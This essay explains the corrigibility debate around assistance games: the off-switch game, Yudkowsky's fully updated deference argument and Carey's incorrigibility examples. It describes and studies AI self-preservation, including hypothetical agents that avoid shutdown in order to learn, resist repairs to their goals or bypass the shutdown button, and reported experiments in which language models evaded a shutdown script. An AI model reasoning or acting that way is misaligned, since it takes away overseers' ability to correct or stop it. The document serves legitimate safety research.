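# The problem of fully updated deference and the corrigibility of assistance-game agents

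## Why would an AI that is unsure what humans want let itself be switched off?

The problem of fully updated deference is an objection to a well-known proposal for keeping advanced AI under human control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and several colleagues proposed building AI systems that try to do what people want even though they are unsure what that is, and that learn more about it as they go. They showed that such a system can have a reason to let people switch it off. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered, on the website Arbital, that this reason disappears once the system expects to learn enough without human correction. In 2017 Ryan Carey added that an error in the system's model of human values can also remove it. Both objections start from a small piece of mathematics and are hard to judge without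 it.

### The shutdown problem

An agent with a fixed goal will usually do worse at that goal if someone switches it off. Russell's stock example is a robot sent to fetch coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If the robot can foresee the shutdown and prevent it, its goal gives it a reason to do so, even if nobody programmed in an instinct for survival. It might disable the switch or persuade the operators that nothing is wrong.

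Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that staying switched on may help with one of an agent's goals and hinder others, so we can't infer that it would resist shutdown until we know all its goals and how much weight each one has. The experimental evidence is also mixed. In a study by Schlatter and colleagues that Thorstad discusses, thirteen language models worked through maths problems and learned partway that their next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all since superseded) got round the shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. A prompt telling them to comply cut this to 2 percent or less in the two OpenAI models but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team then found that explaining exactly how to comply removed the behaviour in the three models it examined. These results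 may reflect unclear instructions as much as anything, and they don't show what a far more capable agent would have reason to do.

Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and colleagues named the desirable property "corrigibility" in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*. Under their definition, a corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report them, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

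Soares and colleagues then tried to write a utility function that would secure this for a single shutdown button. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, higher for better ones, and a rational agent in this literature picks the action with the highest expected utility, the probability-weighted average over possible outcomes. The obvious construction rewards the agent for its ordinary task if nobody presses the button and for shutting down if somebody does. They proved that if the shutdown reward is too low, the agent will accept some loss to stop people pressing the button, and if it is too high, the agent will accept some loss to make them press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. Somewhere in between, the agent is indifferent to whether the button is pressed, so it has no motive to resist shutdown or to keep the button working.

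Russell's group wanted to go beyond indifference and give the agent a positive reason to defer, that is, to leave the decision with the human. They tried to do this by making the agent uncertain about its utility function. Soares and colleagues had already considered that idea and doubted it, because programmers could also make a mistake in the rule the agent uses to work out the right behaviour.

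### Uncertainty about the goal

An agent with value uncertainty starts with a probability distribution over possible utility functions, called its prior, instead of one fixed function. When evidence comes in, the agent shifts probability towards the possibilities under which that evidence was more likely, and the result is its posterior. The value of information is how much the agent expects its decision to improve if it sees some evidence before deciding. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this value is never negative for an agent that maximises expected utility, is certain to update in the standard way and gives up nothing to get the evidence, as Neth (2025) recounts in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. At worst, the agent does what it would have done without the evidence.

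Uncertainty about its utility function changes an agent's behaviour only if the agent might get further evidence, which in the Berkeley proposal comes from people. An agent that can never learn more will behave exactly like one whose fixed goal is the average of its distribution over utility functions.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2016) modeled this as a game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL). They named the game CIRL too, but Russell now calls it an assistance game. A human and an AI share one reward function, which the human knows and the AI has only a prior over. At each step, both players observe the state of the world and act, each sees what the other did, and both receive the same reward. The AI should learn to satisfy the human's desires without adopting them, for example by bringing coffee to a human who likes it in the morning, without wanting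 any itself. Because the reward is shared, the human gains by teaching and the AI gains by learning, although the rules don't mention either activity. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the AI can play its part optimally while tracking only the current state and its current beliefs about the reward function, regardless of how it formed those beliefs.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the assistance game to a single round. The AI is considering one action, whose worth to the human is U. The human knows U, and the AI has a probability distribution over it. The AI moves first. It can act at once, which covers every way of bypassing the human, including disabling the switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either press the switch or let the action go ahead. Shutdown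 counts as zero, so a positive U means that the action is better than doing nothing.

| The AI's move | Payoff if the human would press the switch | Payoff if the human would allow the action |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |

Write π(U) for the probability that the human allows an action of worth U. The AI's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

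where E stands for an expected value under the AI's beliefs. The first term is what waiting is worth, and the second is the better of the two alternatives. When Δ is positive, the AI does best by waiting.

If lightning worked the switch instead of a person, π would be a constant, waiting would be worth a fixed fraction of E[U], and Δ could never be positive. The incentive to wait therefore depends entirely on a connection between the press and U.

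A rational human presses the switch exactly when U is negative, so the human's choice perfectly tracks whether the action is bad. By Theorem 1, Δ is then never negative, and it is strictly positive whenever the AI gives some probability to U being above zero and some to U being below it. Waiting avoids the expected losses from acting at once when U is negative, and it keeps the expected gains that the AI would give up by switching itself off when U is positive. Δ is the smaller of these two amounts. So the AI can be highly confident that its action is good and still do better by waiting, because this human will stop it only when the action is bad.

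If the AI is certain of the value of U, waiting for the human is optimal only when the human is rational (Corollary 1), and even then it only ties with the best alternative. For example, if the AI is certain its action is worth 10 units and the human would wrongly stop it one time in twenty, waiting loses half a unit on average.

People do err, and some of them should not have the switch at all. The authors' example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which had better not offer the child a big red off switch. To represent error they use a "noisily rational" human, who nearly always chooses correctly when a lot is at stake and comes close to tossing a coin when little is. Theorem 2 assumes that the AI's beliefs about U form a normal, bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Then

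Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

σ² measures the AI's uncertainty. The slope π′(U) is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as the action gets better, so its average is a rough measure of how well the human's choices track U. This average is zero for lightning. The mean μ is the AI's best estimate of U, and C is the event that the human overrules what the AI would have done on that estimate alone, by pressing the switch when μ is positive or letting the action run when μ is negative. The product |μ| · Pr(C) is therefore the loss the AI would expect if the overruling came at random. The AI does better by waiting when the first term is larger than the second. As σ² shrinks towards zero, the first term vanishes, but the second does not if the human still makes mistakes.

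### A worked example

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) calculates the value of each move for any beliefs and any rates of human error, without assuming normal distributions. The arithmetic is short when there are two possible outcomes.

Suppose an AI is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting for a rational human to decide whether to switch it off has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, since the human switches the AI off in the bad case, making the payoff zero. If the human also wrongly presses the switch 5 percent of the time when the action is good, the value of waiting falls to 0.8 × 0.95 × 10 = 7.6, which is still well above 4.

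If the AI is more confident, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, acting is worth 9.9 − 0.2 = 9.7. Waiting for the fallible human is worth 0.99 × 0.95 × 10 = 9.405, so the AI does better by acting without asking. The human is as reliable as before, and only the AI's uncertainty has shrunk. Acting becomes better than waiting once the AI's confidence passes roughly 97.6 percent.

The posterior probabilities explain why the result changes between the two cases. In the first, a press leaves the AI with a probability of about 83 percent that the action was bad, and the action's expected worth drops to −15, so the AI's own calculation agrees with the human's. In the second, a press is more likely to be a slip than a warning. The probability that the action was bad rises only to about 17 percent, and the action still has an expected worth of roughly +5, which the AI forgoes if it waits and the human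 stops it. The comparison with Good's theorem, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves draw, is therefore inexact here because, as Neth observes, an AI that waits has to abide by the human's verdict as well as learn it.

Even a small rate of user error may remove the AI's reason to ask first. Neth adapts an example from Russell's book *Human Compatible*, in which an AI assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for its user. If the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely, then booking outright is worth 40 on average and asking first is worth 40.5. Asking is no longer better if the user gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2 percent of the time.

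The game is deliberately simple. It has one round and one human, whose decision is the AI's only source of information about U. *The Off-Switch Game* flags this restriction because an AI with other sources might disable the switch and consult those instead. The game also gives the human all the information the AI has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption and proves that the AI can then sometimes do better by not asking the human, even if the human is perfectly rational.

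### How uncertain should the AI be?

Exaggerating an AI's uncertainty about what humans want strengthens its incentive to wait for them, but can make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this by simulating a population of customers, with the AI receiving a noisy reading of what each customer wants. The AI delivered the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Value fell as the AI deferred more than that, and it fell more steeply when the AI had more actions to choose from. In Remark 2, they advise designers to represent the uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

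Russell built these results into a wider proposal in *Human Compatible*, published in 2019. He argues against what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine optimises it. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, argues that there is very little chance of stating human objectives completely and correctly outside artificial settings such as a Go board, and that a highly competent machine with a wrong objective is enough to cause a catastrophe. He would replace the standard model with three principles, which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The first is that the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. The second is that it starts out uncertain what those preferences are. The third is that human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Russell counts commands, requests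 and even inaction as behaviour, so pressing an off switch is also behaviour for the machine to interpret.

Assistance games formalize these principles. Russell regards the off switch as the core of the control problem because people who can turn a machine off may also be able to control it in other ways. In a July 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he said that machines that solve assistance games defer to humans and, in the extreme case, are "happy to be switched off". He also reported early progress in running such a system in Minecraft, but said a replacement for products like ChatGPT was "still some distance away".

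## Why might the AI stop deferring once it expects to learn enough?

The off-switch game ends after one decision, and the AI can learn only from the human's choice. Yudkowsky's argument, in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, concerns an AI with more time and more ways to learn. This AI might defer to humans at the start because they know something it doesn't. If it can get that knowledge from them and then do better on its own, it has a reason to keep them away from the switch while it learns.

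### The case for shutting down

Yudkowsky first builds the case for deference. He imagines an AI that thinks one of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, is correct, and initially gives each a probability of one third. Its meta-utility function determines which of them it should hold, given what it observes. He assumes that no single outcome comes close to the best attainable under all three, because otherwise the AI could aim for that outcome and its uncertainty wouldn't matter.

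The rule also ties the correct function to human behaviour. If U₂ is correct, the AI expects people to pursue some values of their own, V₂, and to achieve something pretty good by the standard of U₂. The same goes for the other two functions. People don't have to share the function exactly or be especially skilled at pursuing it. Inverse reinforcement learning, the technique behind the Berkeley proposal, assumes such a link because it infers what people want from what they do.

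Suppose the AI comes to favour U₁ and starts acting on it. Its programmers see this and walk towards the shutdown button. Under the AI's rule, they would be unlikely to do that if U₁ were correct, so it drops U₁ and splits its probability equally between U₂ and U₃. It can now keep pursuing U₁ (policy π₁), switch to U₂ (π₂) or U₃ (π₃), pursue the average of the two (π₄), or shut down and leave the world to the humans (π₅). Shutdown had a value of zero in the off-switch game, but here it is worth whatever the humans then achieve.

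Write m for the best outcome the AI can reach by maximising the average, and v₂ and v₃ for what the humans would achieve if U₂ or U₃ were correct. The AI prefers shutdown when

½ · U₂(m) + ½ · U₃(m) < ½ · U₂(v₂) + ½ · U₃(v₃)

On the left, a single plan has to serve two different utility functions, while on the right, the humans pursue something suited to the correct one. No outcome the AI can reach has a higher average than m, so if shutdown beats π₄, it also beats the first three policies.

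In an invented example, the AI's best outcome under U₂ scores 100 by U₂ and 0 by U₃, and its best outcome under U₃ scores 100 by U₃ and 0 by U₂. A compromise scores 55 under both, and continuing with U₁ scores 0 under both. If the AI shuts down, the humans score 60 on their own under whichever function is correct. Guessing between U₂ and U₃ scores 50 on average. Shutdown has the highest expected score, so the AI shuts down, even though it would do far better than the humans if it knew which function to pursue.

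Uncertainty gives the AI a reason to defer only if compromises between the possible utility functions are poor. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that thinks the correct function must value either paperclips or staples. That AI won't defer, because filling half the universe with each will probably do better on average than anything humans are likely to do. But he thinks a realistic meta-utility function would cover a very wide range of possibilities, which favours the humans. If there were ten equally likely functions, and an outcome that was ideal for one was worthless by the others, a guess would be worth only 10 points on average, while the humans would still score 60.

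### The sixth policy

The AI could instead follow π₆, under which it avoids shutdown, gathers as much evidence as it can about which function is correct, and then optimises the result. Suppose this settles the question but loses the AI 5 points.

| Policy | Score if U₂ is correct | Score if U₃ is correct | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₁: continue with U₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| π₂: switch to U₂ | 100 | 0 | 50 |
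| π₃: switch to U₃ | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| π₄: pursue the average | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| π₅: shut down | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| π₆: avoid shutdown, learn, then optimise | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Shutdown would become the better choice again only if learning lost the AI more than 40 points. The evidence doesn't have to be conclusive. If it left the AI with a probability p that its favoured function was correct, π₆ would be worth 100p − 5, which is more than the 60 from shutdown when p is above 65 percent. A wider range of candidate functions doesn't make shutdown the better choice either. It lowers the value of guessing, but the AI can still expect 95 from learning first unless learning loses it more points.

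A weaker AI would shut down instead. If the best outcome it could achieve with full knowledge were worth 64, learning first would yield 59, which is less than the value of shutting down. So Yudkowsky directs the argument at proposals scaled up to "sufficiently high intelligence".

The humans' score of 60 may also be too low. A reader commenting on Arbital notes that people who switch off an AI will almost certainly use another one, quite possibly an improved version of the same system. If the AI expected them to score 97 with that help, it would shut down after all. But it would have to believe that the people and their new system would pursue something very close to the correct function as its own rule defines it. The reader acknowledges that it would also face the familiar problem of whether to trust new versions of itself.

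Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged the incentive behind π₆ when they warned that an AI with other sources of information might disable the switch and consult those sources first. Their theorems still hold, because they concern a game without such sources, but they don't cover an AI that can read, watch people and ask them questions.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), from the same Berkeley group, showed that a robot can defer less as it learns. In their model, a human who sometimes makes mistakes gives the robot an order in every round. The robot uses the orders to estimate what the human values, then does whatever is best on that estimate. In simulations with ten possible actions, it obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only orders that were optimal anyway. Milli and colleagues proved that any robot whose estimate converges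 on the truth will eventually follow only optimal orders. If the human never erred, the best robot would obey every order.

Milli and colleagues count the disobedience as a benefit, because the robot produces more value for its owner than a blindly obedient one would. Their model has no off switch, and what the robot does in one round has no effect on the next, so it never has to protect its chance to learn. The result therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim that deference fades, but not his claim that the AI would resist shutdown.

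### Why it would resist before learning anything

Yudkowsky thinks the AI would be unsafe even early on, while it is still very unsure, because it can foresee the later stage. In the example, it can't predict whether the evidence will favour U₂ or U₃, but it can predict that either way it will be able to score 100 where the humans would score 60. That is enough to make π₆ the best policy today.

The more formal version on Arbital has three premises. The first is that a Bayesian agent can't predict which way its beliefs will move, since someone who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince them should be convinced already. The second is that a sufficiently advanced agent will be at least roughly as good as humans at spotting predictable changes in its beliefs. The third is that its behaviour will look to us as if it had coherent probabilities and utilities, because it will have corrected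 any mistake obvious enough for us to notice. So if we can predict that the AI will eventually want to run the universe without human interference, the AI can predict it too, and will act as if it had already updated. Yudkowsky adds that very good human reasoning would be enough for this, and perhaps even reasoning below human level.

The AI is fully updated once it expects to find no further evidence worth gathering, even if it expects to remain uncertain. Yudkowsky made this point to Russell in an exchange published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He wrote that an AI stops exploring when it doesn't expect to find more evidence that would resolve its remaining uncertainty, and that because it can foresee that moment, it "will act to defend itself now".

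### Could we stop it from learning?

A fully updated AI may still be unsure which function is correct. Like any agent with nothing more to learn, it then acts on the average of the possibilities:

U = P(1) · U₁ + P(2) · U₂ + P(3) · U₃

where P(1), P(2) and P(3) are the probabilities it has ended up with.

In the example, an AI stuck at 50 percent each would pursue the compromise, which is worth 55, while shutdown is worth 60. Yudkowsky considers whether we could therefore rescue the proposal by building an AI that believes it can never find out which function is correct. He concludes that whatever keeps the AI from learning also takes away its reason to defer.

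The humans score 60 under both functions only because they would act differently depending on which one was correct. An AI that believes this can learn which function is correct by watching them. To prevent that, we might have the AI believe that humans act the same way in both cases, and that their actions are fairly good under both U₂ and U₃. But then some outcome scores 60 under both, and the AI can aim for that outcome itself, or more likely for a better one. Alternatively, we might have it believe that human behaviour is unrelated to which function is correct. Then humans would pursue the right thing only about half the time. If what they achieve scores 60 under one function and 0 under the other, deferring to them scores 30 on average, so the AI prefers its own compromise, which scores 55.

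That leaves people who know the answer but give no sign of it until the AI is off. Yudkowsky discusses a similar case in Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*. He writes that if an AI's utility function depends on some fact about its programmers, a sufficiently advanced AI will by default take the programmers apart, learn everything about them down to the molecules, update on it, and keep maximising. Keeping quiet would therefore protect the programmers' secret only from an AI that can't physically extract it.

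How attractive the AI would find learning by taking people apart depends on how the candidate functions score harm to people. A reader of Arbital asks whether an AI that thinks most outcomes are probably disastrous by the standard of the correct function would be held to small steps until it knew more. In the example, if the AI saw a one-in-ten chance that the correct function counted taking people apart as a loss of 500 points, the expected loss would be 50 points, and it would rather shut down than learn that way. But it would have strong reason to look for gentler methods, such as asking questions or reading what people have written. It would still stop deferring once those had worked, so its caution about how to learn would not make it lastingly willing to be corrected.

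### The ideal target

An AI of this kind therefore has something very like a fixed goal from the beginning, although it doesn't yet know what the goal is. Yudkowsky illustrates this in Astral Codex Ten with an AI told to maximise staples if snow is purple and paperclips if it is not. The AI is unsure which to make until it has seen snow, but because snow is white in our world, it was always going to be a paperclip maximiser. On Arbital, an AI's ideal target, T, is the function it arrives at after updating on all the evidence it can reasonably obtain. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently intelligent AI to be exactly as corrigible as one given T at the start.

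The same reasoning applies if the programmers try to repair the meta-utility function. Suppose they find a mistake in the rule that connects human behaviour to the correct utility function, and want to replace that rule with one that leads to a different target. The AI judges the proposal by its current rule. If the new target's best outcome is worth nothing under either U₂ or U₃, accepting the repair scores 0 and preventing it scores 95. The AI therefore has the same reason to resist as an AI with an ordinary fixed utility function that somebody wants to change.

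In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that an agent with a settled goal gains by weakening people's power to override it, because that power lowers the expected success of almost any such goal. This assumes the agent sees no value in the correction itself. An agent whose goal was human welfare would not destroy people, but it could still steer them away from ever using their override. Clark exempts agents that are truly uncertain of their objectives, under the conditions of the off-switch theorems. If Yudkowsky is right, an AI that expects to become fully updated loses that exemption before it has finished learning.

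### How bad would the target be?

Some of these conclusions follow from the set-up, however good or bad T is. An agent that maximises expected utility will prefer learning and then acting to shutting down if the evidence is easy enough to get and would let it outperform the humans. It will treat uncertainty that it can't resolve as a fixed average, and it will judge changes to its meta-utility function by its current one.

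Yudkowsky thinks that for any prior we currently know how to write down, T is likely to be very far from human values, which would make the AI's refusal to shut down dangerous. If T were close to them, the AI would still refuse, but we would have little reason to shut it down. It would be a successful sovereign, meaning an AI that acts on its own judgement of what is good and is safe only if that judgement is right. We could then let it improve itself at whatever speed it chose. Yudkowsky suggests that the young AI would probably even be cautious while it was learning, once we told it that the universe is fragile and that it would do better to wait and learn more before trying anything large.

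He also thinks such a rule may be much simpler than a direct description of everything people value, but he is pessimistic about finding it. He wrote that, as of 2017, others had immediately rejected every formal proposal. The one informal suggestion he mentions is his own idea, coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI works out what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. He doesn't see how to write that as a simple function of what an AI observes. In the 2022 exchange he still held that any rule anyone knows how to state would end up far from human values. The failed proposals are some evidence for this, but they can't show that no rule would succeed.

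Astral Codex Ten illustrates a bad target with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. At first it doesn't know the colour, and the humans argue that it should let them switch it off, since whatever they do afterwards will probably involve the right one. So it asks them their favourite colour, learns that it is red, kills them and makes red paperclips. The AI was uncertain about something people really do know, and it learned the truth, but everything it would ever consider involved paperclips.

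Arbital lists several cases in which a smaller gap between T and human values would not lead to conflict. T and human values might have the same best outcomes even if they rank other outcomes differently. The AI's goal might be a limited task that leaves most of the world alone. People might find the AI's preferred outcome good enough not to fight over, or the AI might expect to lose more by fighting than by giving way. The argument therefore holds only if T is wrong enough that people want to stop the AI and the AI gains by preventing them.

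### An agent that expects to be wrong

Yudkowsky still sees a use for uncertainty, because an AI can share our reason for wanting to switch it off only if it can represent the possibility that its utility function is a wrong guess. But we also think the AI may still be wrong after it has seen all the evidence, including the evidence that we are reaching for the switch. He would like the AI to believe this about itself.

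It is hard to see how the AI could keep distrusting its own conclusions, because it would need a belief about its flaws that it didn't treat as more evidence. If the sight of people approaching the shutdown button is evidence about the correct utility function, the AI updates on it. It then considers it a good idea to act on its updated beliefs, because that is how agents of this sort make decisions.

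The hard problem of corrigibility, as Arbital calls it, is to build an agent that thinks of itself as incomplete and of its programmers as an outside force trying to correct mistakes it may be unable to see. The agent would distrust even its own prediction of their correction. Yudkowsky hopes that there is a fairly simple principle behind this, which would be the same for aliens building an AI for their own purposes. An AI might learn it by imagining itself as an error-prone builder of another AI and asking how it would want that AI to behave. He would be uneasy about relying on the principle alone, since an AI that seemed corrigible when less intelligent might reconsider as it became more so, and he suggests keeping it as a backup to more specific safeguards.

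He takes a belief with the right structure from a puzzle called Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper introduced to decision theory in 1978 (Armendt, 2019, *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*). A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. Death works from an appointment book, compiled weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and the man will die only if he is in the city listed in the book. Because the predictions are so reliable, whichever city he chooses is probably the one listed, so his decision is evidence that he chose wrongly. If he decides to flee to Aleppo, he has reason to think that Aleppo is listed and that he should stay. If he then decides to stay, he has reason to think that Damascus is listed.

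Yudkowsky wants an AI to be in a similar position about its values. Whatever it concludes about the correct utility function, it should believe that the conclusion is mistaken, even after accounting for this belief, and that the humans would do better.

Decision theorists have answers to the puzzle. Armendt argues that causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it would bring about, can handle it. As the man keeps revising his beliefs, he should come to think the two cities equally likely to be fatal, and then he has to break the tie. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what it is evidence of. Yudkowsky (2017) explains in *Death in Damascus* that, under this theory, the man is doomed either way and should spend his last day wherever is more comfortable. Yudkowsky prefers logical decision theory, under which the man asks how Death decides whom to warn and then follows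 the policy that would have served him best overall. If Death warns only people whom the warning will lead to their deaths, and collects everyone else without warning, the man should stay in Damascus.

None of these answers applies directly to the AI. They concern how a man should choose between two cities when either may kill him. The AI needs to distrust every other conclusion it could reach about its values and still trust the conclusion that it should let people switch it off. Yudkowsky offers the comparison as a possible line of research, and says it is not clear that any decision theory contains reasoning we could adapt to this problem.

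## What happens if the AI's model of human values is wrong?

Yudkowsky's AI refuses shutdown because it expects to find out what it should be doing. An ordinary programming mistake can make an AI refuse shutdown much sooner. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) replies to *The Off-Switch Game* with a series of small games in which the AI learns from people much as the Berkeley group proposed, except that its reward function may contain an error.

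### A sign error

In the first game, the AI chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to the human, and a risky one, worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely, and only the human knows which is correct. The human tells the AI which action to take, and the AI then decides whether to obey. It treats the order as evidence about θ, assuming that the human orders the better action more than 99 percent of the time.

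Nine times out of ten, the AI has this reward function. One time in ten it has a plus sign where the minus should be, so it values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. It has the correct prior over θ, but it doesn't know that the sign may be wrong.

For the faulty AI, the risky action beats the safe one whatever θ is, so learning about θ would not change its choice. If the human orders the safe action, the AI can only interpret this as a mistake. The human loses 50 if the AI is faulty and θ is 1, which has a 5 percent chance of happening and so lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5. The human gains at most 2 in the half of cases where θ is 0, and at most 1 in the 45 percent where θ is 1 and the AI works properly, which together add at most 1.45. The expected value of the game is therefore at most −1.05, and the human would do better not to use the AI.

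Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, worth 0, after the AI has started on the risky course but before it has done any harm. The faulty AI still carries on, because it expects 2 or 54 from doing so and 0 from shutting down.

The expected value improves if the programmers hard-code the AI to shut down whenever the human orders it to. The human can then order the safe action first and shutdown second. A working AI takes the safe action and earns 1. A faulty one ignores the first order but, because of the hard-coding, obeys the second and earns 0. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

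The numbers are invented. If the possible loss were below 29 instead of 50, the first game would be worth playing, but the faulty AI would ignore the human's order no matter how large the loss was.

### Ways round the button

Hard-coding obedience works only if the AI can't avoid the situation in which the human can order it to shut down. In four further variants, the AI knows that it is hard-coded to obey, but it can reach the risky outcome by a route that bypasses the button. Carey compares the results with four conditions from Soares and colleagues. A corrigible AI should have an incentive to shut down when told to, and no incentive to prevent the order, to shut itself down unprompted, or to build other agents that don't obey shutdown orders.

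| Game | What happens | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown option, no hard-coding | The faulty AI ignores the order | Shut down when told to |
| Hard-coded, with a way round the button | The faulty AI goes round | Don't prevent the order; don't build disobedient agents |
| The same, with a large reward for shutdown | Even a working AI shuts itself down, and the human gets 0 | Don't shut down unprompted |
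| The same, with a matching reward, when going round costs a little | The faulty AI goes to the button and shuts down when told to | None |
| The same, with a matching reward, when going round gains a little | The faulty AI goes round | Don't prevent the order; don't build disobedient agents |

If the faulty AI gets no reward for shutting down, it bypasses the shutdown button because someone might press it by accident. As far as the AI can tell, no sensible person would choose to stop it.

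The matching reward is a version of Stuart Armstrong's "utility indifference". It gives the AI the same reward for shutting down as the AI would have expected from carrying on from the button. The AI then doesn't mind being at the button, so a trivial disadvantage or benefit decides whether it goes there. Carey thinks a benefit is as realistic as a disadvantage, because the AI might find another use for the button's parts or computing resources. The same game can describe an AI that removes its own means of shutting down, which is why it also breaks the condition about building other agents.

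One could instead set the reward so that the AI is indifferent between shutting down and avoiding shutdown altogether. Its choice would then often be undefined. If the human broke the ties, the AI would have to defer every time its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, so there would be little point in giving it autonomy. Carey leaves this problem unsolved.

### Why more evidence doesn't help

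Carey's AI disobeys on its first move, without having to foresee anything. It is still unsure about θ at that point, and learning θ exactly would not make it obey. Yudkowsky's AI does need foresight, but its programmers can write the code without error and still cause the problem by choosing a rule that leads to a bad target.

The faulty AI is uncertain about θ but not about the sign, which is where its error lies. Suppose it gave the minus sign a 1 percent chance of being correct, and that people order the wrong action half a percent of the time. If it were then ordered to take the safe action, it would think it about 50 percent likely that the sign should be a minus and that θ is 1. The expected worth of the risky action would drop to about −11, and it would obey. Because the faulty AI instead gives the minus sign zero probability, no number of orders can have this effect.

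In a comment on Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022), Gleave connects this with fully updated deference. If an AI has finished learning and is wrongly convinced that you love vanilla ice cream, asking for chocolate won't help. It may conclude that you have a bias against admitting your plain tastes.

Programmers could try to make the AI uncertain about everything that could matter, but Carey objects that nobody can compute with every possible world and value function, so they will have to use approximations. Those approximations would need to be free of bugs and let the AI learn whatever turned out to be important later. A wrong prior or a badly chosen discount rate, which sets how much the AI cares about the future, could cause the same trouble as a wrong sign, and people want a shutdown button precisely for when something else has gone wrong.

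### Could the AI notice the mistake?

Milli and colleagues, whose simulated robots obeyed less as they learned, had already studied robots with wrong models of human values. In their simulations, the human's values are weights on features of each action, such as its speed or cost. A robot whose model leaves out some features disobeys more than it should, and can do worse than one that follows every order. A robot whose model includes extra, irrelevant features obeys more than it needs to but still ends up doing as well as possible. They therefore advise designers to err on the side of a model that is too complex.

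They also propose a way for the robot to detect missing features. Suppose the robot estimates the human's values by maximum likelihood, meaning it picks the values that make the orders so far most probable and ignores any prior. It will then follow the first order it receives as long as some set of values in its model would make that order the best one. If it wouldn't follow the first order, its model is probably missing a feature.

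The robot starts with a trial period in which it obeys every order. It calculates the share of these orders that it would have obeyed had each been the first it received. If the share is close to one, the robot starts acting on its own estimate of what the human wants. Otherwise, it keeps obeying permanently. Milli and colleagues use the term "policy mixing" for this kind of switch between obedience and independent judgement. With a trial of ten orders, the robot did better than one without this check when features were missing from its model, and just as well when none were.

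In Carey's counterexample, a robot can't tell two actions apart and gives both the same label. The human repeatedly orders the better one during the trial. The check compares these orders with the robot's predictions, but the robot records orders and predictions alike under that label, so they always match and it passes. Once it acts independently, it always carries out the worse action, and the losses grow without limit. If the better action were shutting down, the robot would ignore shutdown orders permanently.

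Carey concludes that shutdown should not depend on the prior, the reward function and the list of actions all being right. He wants a small module, simple enough to verify rigorously, that detects shutdown orders and can override everything else. Even when much else in the system is wrong, the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it. He thinks it "quite feasible" to describe such a system within CIRL, but he doesn't describe one, and his own variants show how easily an AI can acquire a reason to bypass a module that works perfectly. Later designs, such as the one in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), try to supply the missing incentive directly.

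### A wrong model of how people behave

An AI can have the right candidate goals and still be impossible to correct in time if it misreads what people do. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show this in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* with a robot that helps someone build a shape out of four blocks. Two blocks are already in place. The person wants either both remaining blocks at the side, or a mixed shape with one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the last.

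The robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone. Someone working alone who wanted the mixed shape would be equally happy to start at the side or on top, so a block at the side is only weak evidence against it. Suppose the person wants both blocks at the side, and the robot initially gives this a probability of 20 percent. After the person places a block at the side, the robot raises this to 33 percent, still thinks the mixed shape more likely, and puts the last block on top. If the person places a block on top instead, the robot is sure that they want the mixed shape and finishes it. Neither move prevents the wrong result whenever the robot's initial probability for the true goal is below a third.

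Lazarski and Fernández Fisac fix this by having the robot assume that people choose their moves partly to be understood. Someone who wanted the mixed shape would then start on top, because that leaves no doubt, so the robot can infer from a block at the side that the person wants the other shape. They prove that this works from any starting belief if the person is perfectly rational and the game lets them signal a goal without giving anything up.

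But the repair is another assumption about people, so someone who wanted the mixed shape and started at the side without thinking about the robot would now get the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that the robot at least responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over the outcome.

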